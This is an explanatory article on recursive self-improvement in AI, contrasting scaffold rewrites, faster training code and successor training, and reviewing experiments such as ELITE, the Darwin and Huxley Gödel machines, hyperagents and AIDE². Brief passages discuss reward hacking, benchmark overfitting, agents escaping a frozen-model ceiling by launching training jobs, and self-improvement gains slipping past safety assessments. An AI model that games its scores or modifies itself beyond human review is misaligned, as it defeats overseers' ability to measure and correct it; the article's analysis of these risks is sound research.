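# Does AI that improves programming tools pose the same risks as AI that improves models?

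## Three things an AI system can improve

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little step-by-step direction from a person. AI companies now use such agents to build AI. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code the company merged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites this figure as background. Recursive self-improvement is the term researchers use when AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones then do the next round of that work better. The term covers several processes that change different parts of the technology, and it is not obvious that they carry the same risks.

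Over a few weeks, an agent at an AI company could make three changes that the company could each truthfully describe as AI improving AI. First, it writes itself a debugging tool so that it can see why a program crashed instead of guessing from the error message. Second, it rewrites part of the company's model-training program, and training now finishes sooner. Third, it helps train its own successor by writing practice problems, grading attempted answers and running experiments to decide how the training should be done.

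An agent is built around a model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. These change only through training or direct editing. A model called once returns an answer and stops. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It includes prompts, tools, memory, tests and the control logic that determines when to call the model again. Development software is the programs that people and agents use to build and test models, such as training code, chip-level routines, data pipelines and evaluation suites.

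### Where each change lands

A compact notation for this comes from Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, who write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) draws the same line with other letters, W for the frozen weights and C for the code that can change. The agent's three changes look like this:

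| Change | What it alters | The agent before and after |
|---|---|---|
| New debugging tool | Scaffold | (θ, Σ) → (θ, Σ′) |
| Faster training program | Development software | (θ, Σ) → (θ, Σ) |
| Trained successor | Weights | (θ, Σ) → (θ′, Σ) |

The debugging tool counts as a change to the agent because it lasts. Ren and colleagues use a separate term for the temporary state of a task, such as intermediate plans and short-term working memory, which the agent normally discards when the task ends. An agent that works out a debugging method changes A if it saves the method as a tool, but not if it loses the method when the task ends.

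To make the successor, the agent supplies examples, grades and settings, and an optimisation algorithm turns them into the new numbers, θ′. Ren and colleagues distinguish this indirect route from the direct one, in which an agent edits its own scaffold through its actions. An engineer can read the debugging tool line by line before the agent starts to use it, but neither the engineer nor the agent can read θ′ that way.

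The faster training program appears in neither term. On the day after the change, the agent has the same weights and the same scaffold as on the day before, and it is no better at anything. The effect comes later, through the next training run. Writing D for development software, which is an addition to the notation of Ren and colleagues:

θ_next = Train(D, data, compute)

A better D does not necessarily produce a better θ_next. If the program does the same calculations in less time and the company changes nothing else, the company gets the same model sooner and at lower cost. The next model improves only if the company spends the savings on improvements such as more training data, a larger model or more experiments.

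Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that mutates programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. It produced a 23% speedup in a kernel (a small routine that runs directly on the chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel is one routine among many, so the whole training run sped up by less than 23%. Schmid also describes an automated loop that ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small program for training language models. About 20 of the resulting changes carried over, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

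The three categories describe how people and agents use a program, so one program can belong to two of them. If the company's engineers adopt the agent's debugging tool to fix their training code, the tool is part of both the scaffold (Σ) and the development software (D). An evaluation suite is scaffold when the agent runs it to check its own edits, and development software when the company runs it to choose between two candidate models. This overlap is one reason to doubt that a company can improve its tools without also changing its models.

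### Repeated and recursive improvement

An agent can improve many times without recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a good test for recursion, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

Suppose an agent fixes 100 bugs a day and gets a better scaffold every week. In the repeated case, an outside engineer of constant skill writes each new scaffold, and each one adds 10 bugs a day. In the recursive case, the agent writes its own scaffolds, and its skill at writing them grows in proportion to its skill at fixing bugs, so each one raises the current rate by 10%. In the last row of the table, the agent still writes its own scaffolds, but improvements get harder to find, and each week's percentage gain is a fifth smaller than the previous week's.

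| Bugs fixed per day | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Recursive | 100 | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 |
| Recursive, with harder finds | 100 | 110 | 119 | 138 | 154 |

After two weeks, repeated and recursive improvement differ by a single bug a day, which no realistic measurement would pick up. And recursion does not have to run away. The agent in the last row really does improve its own improver, yet it levels off at about 163 bugs a day. (With the outside engineer and the same growing difficulty, the figure would be 150.)

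Researchers have to run both cases to find out which one applies. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a fixed-improver control, in which the original improver stays in place while the rest of the system improves. Any gain over that control shows that revising the improver helped. In the table, this gain is the difference between 200 and 259.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent propose 99 rewrites of another agent's scaffold over eight days. They graded each working version on AI research tasks at a fixed budget, so that no version could score higher by using more resources. They accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. They call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. By the stricter test it is repeated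 improvement, because the agent making the edits did not change.

Srikanth and colleagues were aware of the gap and ran what they call an ignition test. An improved agent from about halfway through the earlier run did the editing in three new runs, and the original editor did it in three others. All six runs started from the same scaffold. The improved agent's runs ended at 0.780 on average and the original editor's at 0.782, but the improved agent reached its final level in roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the original editor. With three runs per editor, the researchers judged the result inconclusive.

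Much of this research still depends on the unconfirmed assumption that an agent that does better at tasks will also do better at improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, relies on this assumption when it uses software engineering scores as a stand-in for skill at self-modification. The assumption is reasonable, but the ignition test, which was a direct attempt to check it, was inconclusive.

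In a scaffold loop, an agent rewrites its own scaffold and the rewritten agent makes the next change, while the weights stay the same. In a model loop, an AI system changes its weights or helps train a successor, and the resulting model then does the same. The AlphaEvolve kernel would be part of a model loop only if the Gemini models trained with it went on to find the next speed-up.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

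The worry that such a cycle could run away is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

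The argument doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which could run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers. Other writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" much more narrowly or more loosely. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, complains that some people apply it to any feedback from model capabilities to model improvements, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Among the examples Cunningham (2026) collects in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic apply the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic"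 one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. At the other end, a developer could claim recursive self-improvement after rewriting only prompts, because people who build software agents now use the term for loops that leave the model unchanged and improve something outside it (*Compile Once, Run Cheap*, 2026).

One attempt to sort this out, from an online discussion of AI risk, divides the processes by mechanism:

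- Scaffold improvement gets more out of a model's existing ability by changing the software around it.
- Faster research means that AI speeds up the work of making models, for instance by designing architectures, tuning training settings and running experiments.
- Direct self-modification would be a model that understands its own workings well enough to redesign them on purpose.

The three changes at the start of this section fall into only two of these categories, and none of them is direct self-modification. The debugging tool is scaffold improvement. The faster training program and the work on the successor both count as faster research, because in both the agent does what human researchers do and leaves the training algorithm to find the numbers.

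Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, explains that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement in 2008, he meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Such a system could notice that its working memory was too small and enlarge it. A present-day agent might notice the same fault but not know which weights to change. Lermen expects direct self-modification to be much faster. He also thinks that a system that understood how its own preferences were encoded might preserve them, which would be good only if the preferences were good. If an agent instead trains successors it does not understand, the successors' goals could drift with each generation. This reasoning is about systems that do not exist yet.

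One reader objected to the division, seeing no line between scaffold improvement and faster research. Its author had said that computing power, data, ideas, organisational overhead and testing time hold research back, while scaffold work faces mainly engineering problems. The reader replied that all five limits on research also constrain scaffold work, and accepted only the line between these two categories and direct self-modification.

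The eight-day experiment largely supports the reader's objection. Srikanth and colleagues found that grading a rewrite cost far more than proposing one, and they could not afford enough runs to settle their ignition test. So computing power and testing time do limit scaffold loops, though less tightly than they limit weight updates. A small company got through 99 proposals in about a week, while updates to the weights, according to Ren and colleagues, typically take longer and consume substantial computing power. The objection is a good reason not to treat the two processes as different economic problems, but it does not address the difference in where the changes end up, which may matter more for safety.

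### What would make one loop more dangerous than another

The risks depend partly on how far the gains can go. While the model's weights, θ, stay fixed, a new scaffold is limited to what the model can do with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes that any set of weights has a best attainable quality. This assumption does little to establish how high that limit is, and a successor model would have a new one.

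How quickly an improvement takes effect also matters, because people need time to notice a problem and respond. A scaffold edit can take effect when the agent restarts, while a faster training program doesn't help the agent until it has been used to train a new model. But an agent with better tools may also write the training program sooner, which could shorten the wait for that model.

Errors can last longer in a model's weights than in its tools. A faulty debugging tool misleads the agent until someone deletes it. But if the agent makes a systematic mistake in grading the answers that train its successor, the mistake can become part of the successor's weights, θ′, and there is no file to delete. If the successor then grades the answers for the model after it, the mistake may be passed on again. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as more reversible and weight changes as more stable,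 but stability is a drawback when the change is a mistake.

Last, it matters who can see a change and stop it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate axis from what the system improves. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, where nearly all the work in their survey falls, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the results and control deployment. At the other end, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Either loop can run at any point on that axis. If an agent rewrote its own tools overnight with nobody watching, while a successor model at the same company waited weeks for approval, the tools might be the more urgent concern.

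## How a coding agent rewrites its own tools

A coding agent's scaffold is source code, so the agent can edit it as it would any other program, without access to the model's weights or new skills. The hard part is deciding which edits to keep, because an edit can compile and run but still make the agent worse.

### One edit, followed through two rounds

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) presents the code changes from one scaffold loop in enough detail to follow. (The survey by Ren and colleagues that supplied the notation A = (θ, Σ) is an earlier paper by some of the same people.) The system is called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. The agent started with two tools. One ran commands in a shell, a text interface for operating a computer. The other could view files, create them and replace their entire contents. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash,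 stayed frozen for all ten rounds.

By round 6 the shell tool still had two faults. It didn't pass on a program's exit status, a number that is zero if the program worked and something else if it failed. A command that failed without printing an error therefore looked the same as one that had succeeded. The tool also failed on long output. A command that printed 100,000 lines ran into the time limit, and the agent got nothing back.

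The model began the round by reading the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It wrote seven proposals, each naming a limitation in the code, a mechanism to fix it, and the conditions a complete fix would have to meet. The agent then carried out each proposal in a separate copy of itself. Two of the copies each fixed only one of two faults. The third reported a command's exit status, and the fourth read a command's output continuously instead of waiting for the command to finish.

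Next, a set of scripts checked that each copy still compiled, loaded its tools and had changed only the files it was allowed to change. The model compared the copies that passed, picked out changes that would work together, and wrote them afresh into one new version of the parent. Ren and colleagues later ran four versions of the shell tool on the same two commands, both of which end with exit status 7:

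| Version of the shell tool | Exit status after a silent failure | Lines returned from a long output | Exit status after a long output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | none | timed out | none |
| Third copy | 7 | timed out | none |
| Fourth copy | none | 100,000 | none |
| Merged version | 7 | 100,000 | 7 |

The merged version passed stricter checks, including short trial runs of the agent's main routine. It became the parent for the next round without first being tested on a coding benchmark.

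Rounds 7 and 8 changed nothing, because the model failed to produce a usable set of proposals in round 7 and the merged version failed the stricter checks in round 8. The agent with the repaired shell tool was therefore still the parent in round 9. In that round, one of the copies gained a review step, and the merged version kept it. After solving a task, the agent now reviewed its patch (the changes it was about to submit) and fixed any problems it found.

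The review step proved useful on a task from NodeBB, an open-source forum program. The agent's six-file patch included three files that a database had left behind, totaling 15,710 lines. During the review, the agent deleted those three files with a shell command and left the real code changes intact. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it might have passed without the review, since nobody tested the earlier version.

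These loops typically fix problems with exit codes, long outputs and stray files. A competent engineer who used the agent for a week would probably make many of the same repairs.

### How the loops choose what to build on

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Real agents cannot produce such proofs in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a seemingly useful change, such as a new testing tool, can work well in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Later systems tested their rewrites instead of trying to prove that they would help.

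The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, was an early example built on a language model. In Zhang and colleagues' brief account, one agent generated other agents, and the system updated the first agent according to how useful the others were. They saw a weakness in this and similar systems because the tasks used for scoring may require different skills from those an agent needs to improve itself. To use an example from their later work, a system that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

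The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding both to test an agent and to improve it. It uses the logs of an agent's attempts at a coding benchmark to generate one instruction for improving the agent, which the agent carries out by editing its own code. The new version then attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to 200. Every version that compiles and can still edit code joins an archive.

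The system picks the next parent from this archive at random. High scores and few children each raise an agent's odds, but every agent has some chance of being picked, so the search can recover from a bad step. In one run, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but each later had a descendant that was better than any earlier agent.

Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One change behind the gains was to the file editor, which at first could only show or replace a whole file. The improved editor could show selected lines and replace a selected piece of text. The agent also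 began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one.

However, a high-scoring agent doesn't necessarily produce high-scoring descendants. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and its two children solve 50 and 52, while agent B solves 55 and its two children solve 62 and 65. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick A as the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues (2026), would be more likely to pick B, because it estimates an agent's promise from how well its descendants do. This is closer to measuring skill at improvement, but B's children may do well either because B edits well or because they inherited good code that any editor could have built on.

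In both machines, the agent can't edit part of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the uneditable step that turns benchmark logs into an instruction, and they designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, Jenny Zhang, moves this step into the editable program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

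The hyperagents used this freedom to write record-keeping tools for themselves. One hyperagent added a program that logs every version's scores and calculates whether they are rising. Another tool stored conclusions and plans. One entry concerned the task of predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The agent noted that its latest version was accepting 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%, from 61% for an earlier version. It attributed this to an over-correction in the previous round. Three minutes later, it recorded that it had rewritten the instructions to include explicit grounds for rejection.

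The extra freedom brought no measurable gain in coding. The hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, comparable to the original machine's result. The extra freedom helped in other subjects, where the hand-written instruction step no longer suited the work. In the main experiments, the hyperagents still could not change the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents, which people had set.

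ELITE removes benchmark scores from the loop. Scoring every candidate is expensive, and a score for a whole agent doesn't show which of its changes helped. ELITE instead assumes that a model can read the code of several candidates and judge which changes belong together.

### How the methods compare

In a comparison dated November 2026, Ren and colleagues tested ELITE and the two Gödel machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of changes to real software projects. All three methods started from the same agent and used the same frozen DeepSeek model. The scores are averages over three complete runs of each method.

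| | Starting agent | ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Benchmark attempts during evolution | – | 0 | 810 | 800 |
| Evolution time | – | 4.90 hours | 43.15 hours | 15.66 hours |
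| Cost | – | $8 | $45 | $30 |

The three methods score almost the same on SWE-bench Pro. Each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 percentage points, so fewer than two tasks separate first place from last. The two Gödel machines also had an advantage, because they had used results from these same 60 tasks to decide which agents to develop. Their scores therefore probably overstate how well they would do on new tasks.

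On the two benchmarks that no method used during evolution, ELITE's agent scored 9.3 and 5.3 points higher than the starting agent, while the other two methods' agents stayed within about 1.5 points of it. Some of what those two agents learned from SWE-bench Pro was probably specific to its tasks. But improvements from the Darwin Gödel Machine can transfer. In the original 2025 experiments, an agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That starting agent was much weaker than the one used here, and a weak agent may have faults that lower its score on any benchmark.

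Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, and ELITE again did best on the two unused benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro it fell further behind than in the first comparison. All three systems started at 33.3%, and ELITE reached 45.6%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 48.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 50.0%. The gaps are uncertain because they ran each Gödel machine only once with this model.

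The same trade-off appears in a variant of ELITE that still makes seven separate copies but doesn't merge them. Instead, Ren and colleagues tested each copy on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than any method in the table, but did worse than standard ELITE on Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%). This was also a single run, but it fits the suspicion that choosing an agent by its score on a benchmark improves its performance there partly at the expense of its performance elsewhere.

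ELITE's evolution took less than an eighth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time and less than a third of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, but these times are hard to compare directly because the systems ran different amounts of work in parallel. The Darwin Gödel Machine edited one agent at a time, ELITE could work on seven copies at once, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine shared 20 parallel workers between editing and testing. Cost depends less on how many jobs run in parallel, and ELITE was clearly the cheapest.

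#### What happened without the checks

ELITE uses no scores, so only the model's judgement and the two sets of scripts protect it against a bad edit. Ren and colleagues removed the scripts and ran the system three more times. The final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent. On the other benchmarks they were much worse than the starting agent, at 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot.

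The collapse is surprising because the scripts do little. In the recorded DeepSeek run, they rejected seven of 48 copies. Six were rejected by mistake because a check was overcautious, and the seventh had edited a file it shouldn't have. The stricter checks rejected two of seven merged versions, one for calling tools in the wrong order and one for exceeding a limit on calls. A few rejections may matter because ELITE keeps only one line of descent, so if a broken version gets through, every later version starts from it. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE has no archive of older agents to go back to.

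The danger was already present in the first successful round. When Ren and colleagues later scored the seven copies from that round, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and one solved 3.3%.

Six edits, made separately, each raised the agent's score from 60% to about 80%. The merged version scored 81.7%. The four accepted updates after it added only 5 points in total, and the score dropped twice along the way. Much of ELITE's gain in this run therefore came from repairing a crude starting scaffold, and almost any sensible edit could begin that repair.

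Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on a better-built starting agent, the established open-source mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the frozen model. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The total gain was less than half as large as with the other starting agent, but it was spread more evenly across updates.

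### Whether the agents get better at improving agents

All of these scores measure how well an agent does its tasks, not how well it produces the next change. ELITE's tests had no fixed-improver control, in which the original agent keeps making all the edits, so they can't show whether a better shell tool in round 6 helped with any edit in round 9.

Zhang and colleagues ran this control for the Darwin Gödel Machine by having the original agent make every edit. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. When the improved agents made the edits, scores kept rising and ended higher on both benchmarks. This is evidence of recursion, and it supports the assumption that skill at coding tasks carries over to self-modification. But it comes from the most favourable case, because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task.

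The hyperagent experiments included harder tasks. In one, the agents had to write reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. They practised on making the robot walk forward and were then tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The starting agent scored 0.060. After 100 rounds, the median score was 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and 0.372 with a meta agent that could rewrite itself. The self-rewriting system almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump rather than just stand tall.

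#### Moving the improver to a new subject

A stronger test took the evolved agents out of the subjects in which they had evolved. Zhang and colleagues selected hyperagents that had worked on paper review and robot rewards, and set them to produce agents that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent so that it could edit the task agent but not itself, and let it produce up to 50 new versions. Their measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best version produced, minus the score of the task agent it started from:

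imp@50 = score(best of up to 50 new task agents) − score(starting task agent)

They chose the best version on a separate set of problems, so that the test problems played no part in the choice. The clever part of the design is that they could transfer either half of a hyperagent without the other:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
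| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the half that edits. It had never worked on mathematics grading, and it was editing the same plain task agent as in the first row. The system had therefore become better at improving agents, and its skill at the earlier tasks doesn't explain this. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test, even with an instruction step that people had adapted to the earlier subjects, so what they had learned about improvement didn't transfer to mathematics grading.

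The gain is less impressive than it looks, however. The starting task agent scored zero because the scoring program rejected the format of its answers, however good the grading in them was. Much of the jump from 0 to 0.62 may therefore come from correcting the format. The untrained meta agent usually failed to do even that in 50 attempts, so the difference in editing skill is real, but it is a difference in how well each meta agent repaired a broken agent.

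A further run is a better guide to what happens with a working agent. It started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark. A transferred meta agent, now also allowed to edit itself, worked on the grader for 200 rounds, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

In another 200-round experiment, Zhang and colleagues let both evolved and fresh hyperagents keep rewriting themselves. The evolved ones ended with a median score of 0.640 and the fresh ones with 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier learning gave the evolved agents a head start, but the fresh agents had mostly caught up by the end. If improvements had compounded strongly, the gap should have widened. Zhang and colleagues take the result as support for the possibility of compounding, but they state that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating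 improvement.

#### What AIDE² shows

The AI company Weco announced its self-improving system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), and published a full paper in September. Srikanth and colleagues used this system in the eight-day run described in the previous section. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, edited a stripped-down agent.

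By the end, the stripped-down agent scored 0.778 on the tasks used to choose between versions, against 0.749 for the production agent. It also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. Two further runs of the same procedure also produced improvements, though one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

Some of the changes went deeper than repairs to a shell tool:

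- The original agent always refined its best solution so far. The final version keeps five different strategies in play, and every five steps it tries its best solution under a different strategy.
- The original agent put its entire history into each prompt. The final version uses a short summary, which made a typical prompt between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts are cheaper, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.
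- One scoring program crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed, and a rewrite fixed the fault.

Not every change had an effect. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the outside benchmark runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They say it is still unclear which parts of the final agent contribute to its performance and which are leftovers.

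This is strong evidence that a loop can improve an agent's research ability. The gains extended to improving a weather program's forecasts by changing its core calculations, a task unlike anything in the run. On this task, every run of the improved agents arrived at the same family of changes, while the production agent found a comparable solution in at most one run of three.

However, the production agent made every edit in that run. So only the ignition test, in which an evolved agent took over the editing, gives evidence on whether the agents got better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues claim only that the evolved agent showed no obvious loss of ability at editing, not that it is a better editor than the production agent or needs fewer steps.

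This result doesn't show whether the rewrites made the agent better at improving agents, because the test compared the evolved agent with the production agent and never tried the stripped-down agent it descended from as an editor. If the stripped-down agent would have been a poor editor, then drawing level with the production agent would mean that the evolved agent had become much better at improving agents. If the stripped-down agent would have done just as well, the rewrites had added nothing to its editing skill.

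## Whether an unchanged model limits the gains

The scaffold loops described so far all kept the model's weights fixed, and some made most of their progress in the first few rounds. If fixed weights firmly limited what any scaffold could achieve, a company could let an agent rewrite its own tools, knowing the improvement would run out, and save its closest scrutiny for new models.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (September 2026), Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an unchanged model probably limits the gains, but argue that this limit offers less protection than it seems to. They prove that gains on a capped score must shrink, but they apply the proof to AI agents using two assumptions they did not test.

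### Why gains on a capped score must shrink

Suppose an agent revises a program in rounds, and a score between 0 and 1 measures the program's quality, such as the share of tests it passes. Write V₀ for the starting score and η₁, η₂ and so on (the Greek letter eta) for the average gain in each round. After T rounds the average score is

V_T = V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

The score can't go above 1, so the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

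η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀

This is true however many rounds the agent runs. An endless series of positive gains can have a finite total only if the gains approach zero. An agent that starts at 0.60 has 0.40 left to gain, so at most eight rounds can add 0.05 or more, and at most 40 can add 0.01 or more.

The proof does not rule out a large gain after a series of small ones. An agent could gain 0.01 in each of ten rounds and then 0.20 in the eleventh, after it writes itself a useful tool. The proof also does not establish how soon the gains will become small.

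A company that trained a new model every month would also see its gains shrink on any test with a maximum score, because its models would approach that maximum. So a plateau in an agent's benchmark score is not, by itself, evidence that an unchanged model is limiting the agent.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues contrast this with a case in which an agent escapes diminishing returns. If every round adds at least some fixed amount c, then T rounds add at least cT, and the total eventually passes any limit. This can't happen on a score capped at 1, where an agent that started at 0.60 and gained 0.01 per round would reach the maximum after 40 rounds. The escape case therefore needs a measure with no maximum. One candidate is the time horizon, which has no maximum because a task can always be longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task,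 measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent can complete with a given reliability.

The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent trend. Here are three successive versions of an imaginary agent:

| Version | Success rate | Gain in success rate | Tasks per failure | Gain in tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 99% | 9 points | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1,000 | 900 |

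The second improvement is a tenth the size of the first when measured by success rate, but ten times as large when measured by tasks per failure. Someone deciding how long to leave the agent unsupervised would care more about tasks per failure.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect progress to slow even on a measure with no maximum. The agent might overfit to a fixed set of tests, and the remaining errors would get harder to fix. It might also reward hack, raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They don't prove any of this, and they point out that reward hacking corrupts the measurement without limiting what the agent can do.

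### Two assumptions about a frozen model

The growth assumption is that rewriting the scaffold can expand the set of changes an agent can make, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its fixes work because one test passes and fails at random. It writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, which lets it check fixes it couldn't check before, and it keeps the script for later rounds.

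The ceiling assumption is that any set of weights W has a best attainable quality, V*(W), which no scaffold that the model can build will exceed:

V(z) ≤ V*(W) for every result z the agent can reach

Under these assumptions, an agent may improve unevenly as its scaffold lets it do more, but it eventually levels off at or below V*(W). Exceeding that limit requires changing the weights.

A version of the growth assumption has good theoretical support. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) study the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. The model can answer only whether a link runs directly from point A to point B. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model about links from each of them, and adds any new points to the list. This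 simple search always gets the right answer.

They then prove that no model with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can solve every such problem in a single pass, even if it first writes out a short chain of reasoning. The proof depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, NL ⊄ TC⁰. Roughly, this means that some problems need very little memory but more sequential steps than a fixed-depth network can perform; the scaffold supplies the additional steps.

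This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the scaffold handles the difficult part, the search, and the model only looks up links. Any current coding agent could write and run that search itself, so it already has most of this advantage, and the proof doesn't show how much a better scaffold would improve it.

Gai and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using a small model with 1.7 billion weights to solve competition mathematics problems. A scaffold that called the model 85 times and combined several attempts into new ones scored 43.6%. When the researchers trained the same model to reproduce the scaffold's work in a single pass, its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights, working alone, closed the gap. On this task, the scaffold therefore helped the small model about as much as extra size helped a model without one.

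The ceiling assumption is harder to assess. On a capped score, a ceiling trivially exists, since nothing can score above 1. The assumption is informative only if V*(W) is below the maximum or the measure has no maximum, and nobody knows how to calculate V*(W) in either case.

The ceiling also applies only if the weights stay frozen in practice. A scaffold with access to a training service could start a job that changes them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own further training. The ceiling doesn't apply to SEAL, although its performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated. For safety purposes, an agent that can send questions to a stronger model wouldn't be bound by its own model's limits either.

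Even if an unchanged model does limit the gains, the limit may be above the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. For example, an agent might score 0.50 on a test of some hazardous ability that experts consider dangerous at 0.70. The agent rewrites its scaffold and gains 0.10, then 0.07, then 0.049, with each gain 30% smaller than the one before. At that rate its score would level off at about 0.83, but it would pass 0.70 in the third round. Anyone watching for accelerating progress would see only a slowdown. Developers' safety policies mostly tie reassessment to training, so all these gains could occur between two assessments.

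### Testing whether revision levels off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave mini-swe-agent 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. On each task the agent made one attempt and could then revise it up to three times. The researchers tested two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave the agent either no information about its previous attempt, its previous patch, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

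The score was the share of tests passed, and the researchers tracked each task's best score so far. The average gains were:

| | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Sonnet's gains more than halved from each revision to the next. Haiku's fell sharply once and then hardly at all, so three revisions are too few to tell whether the gains would have kept falling.

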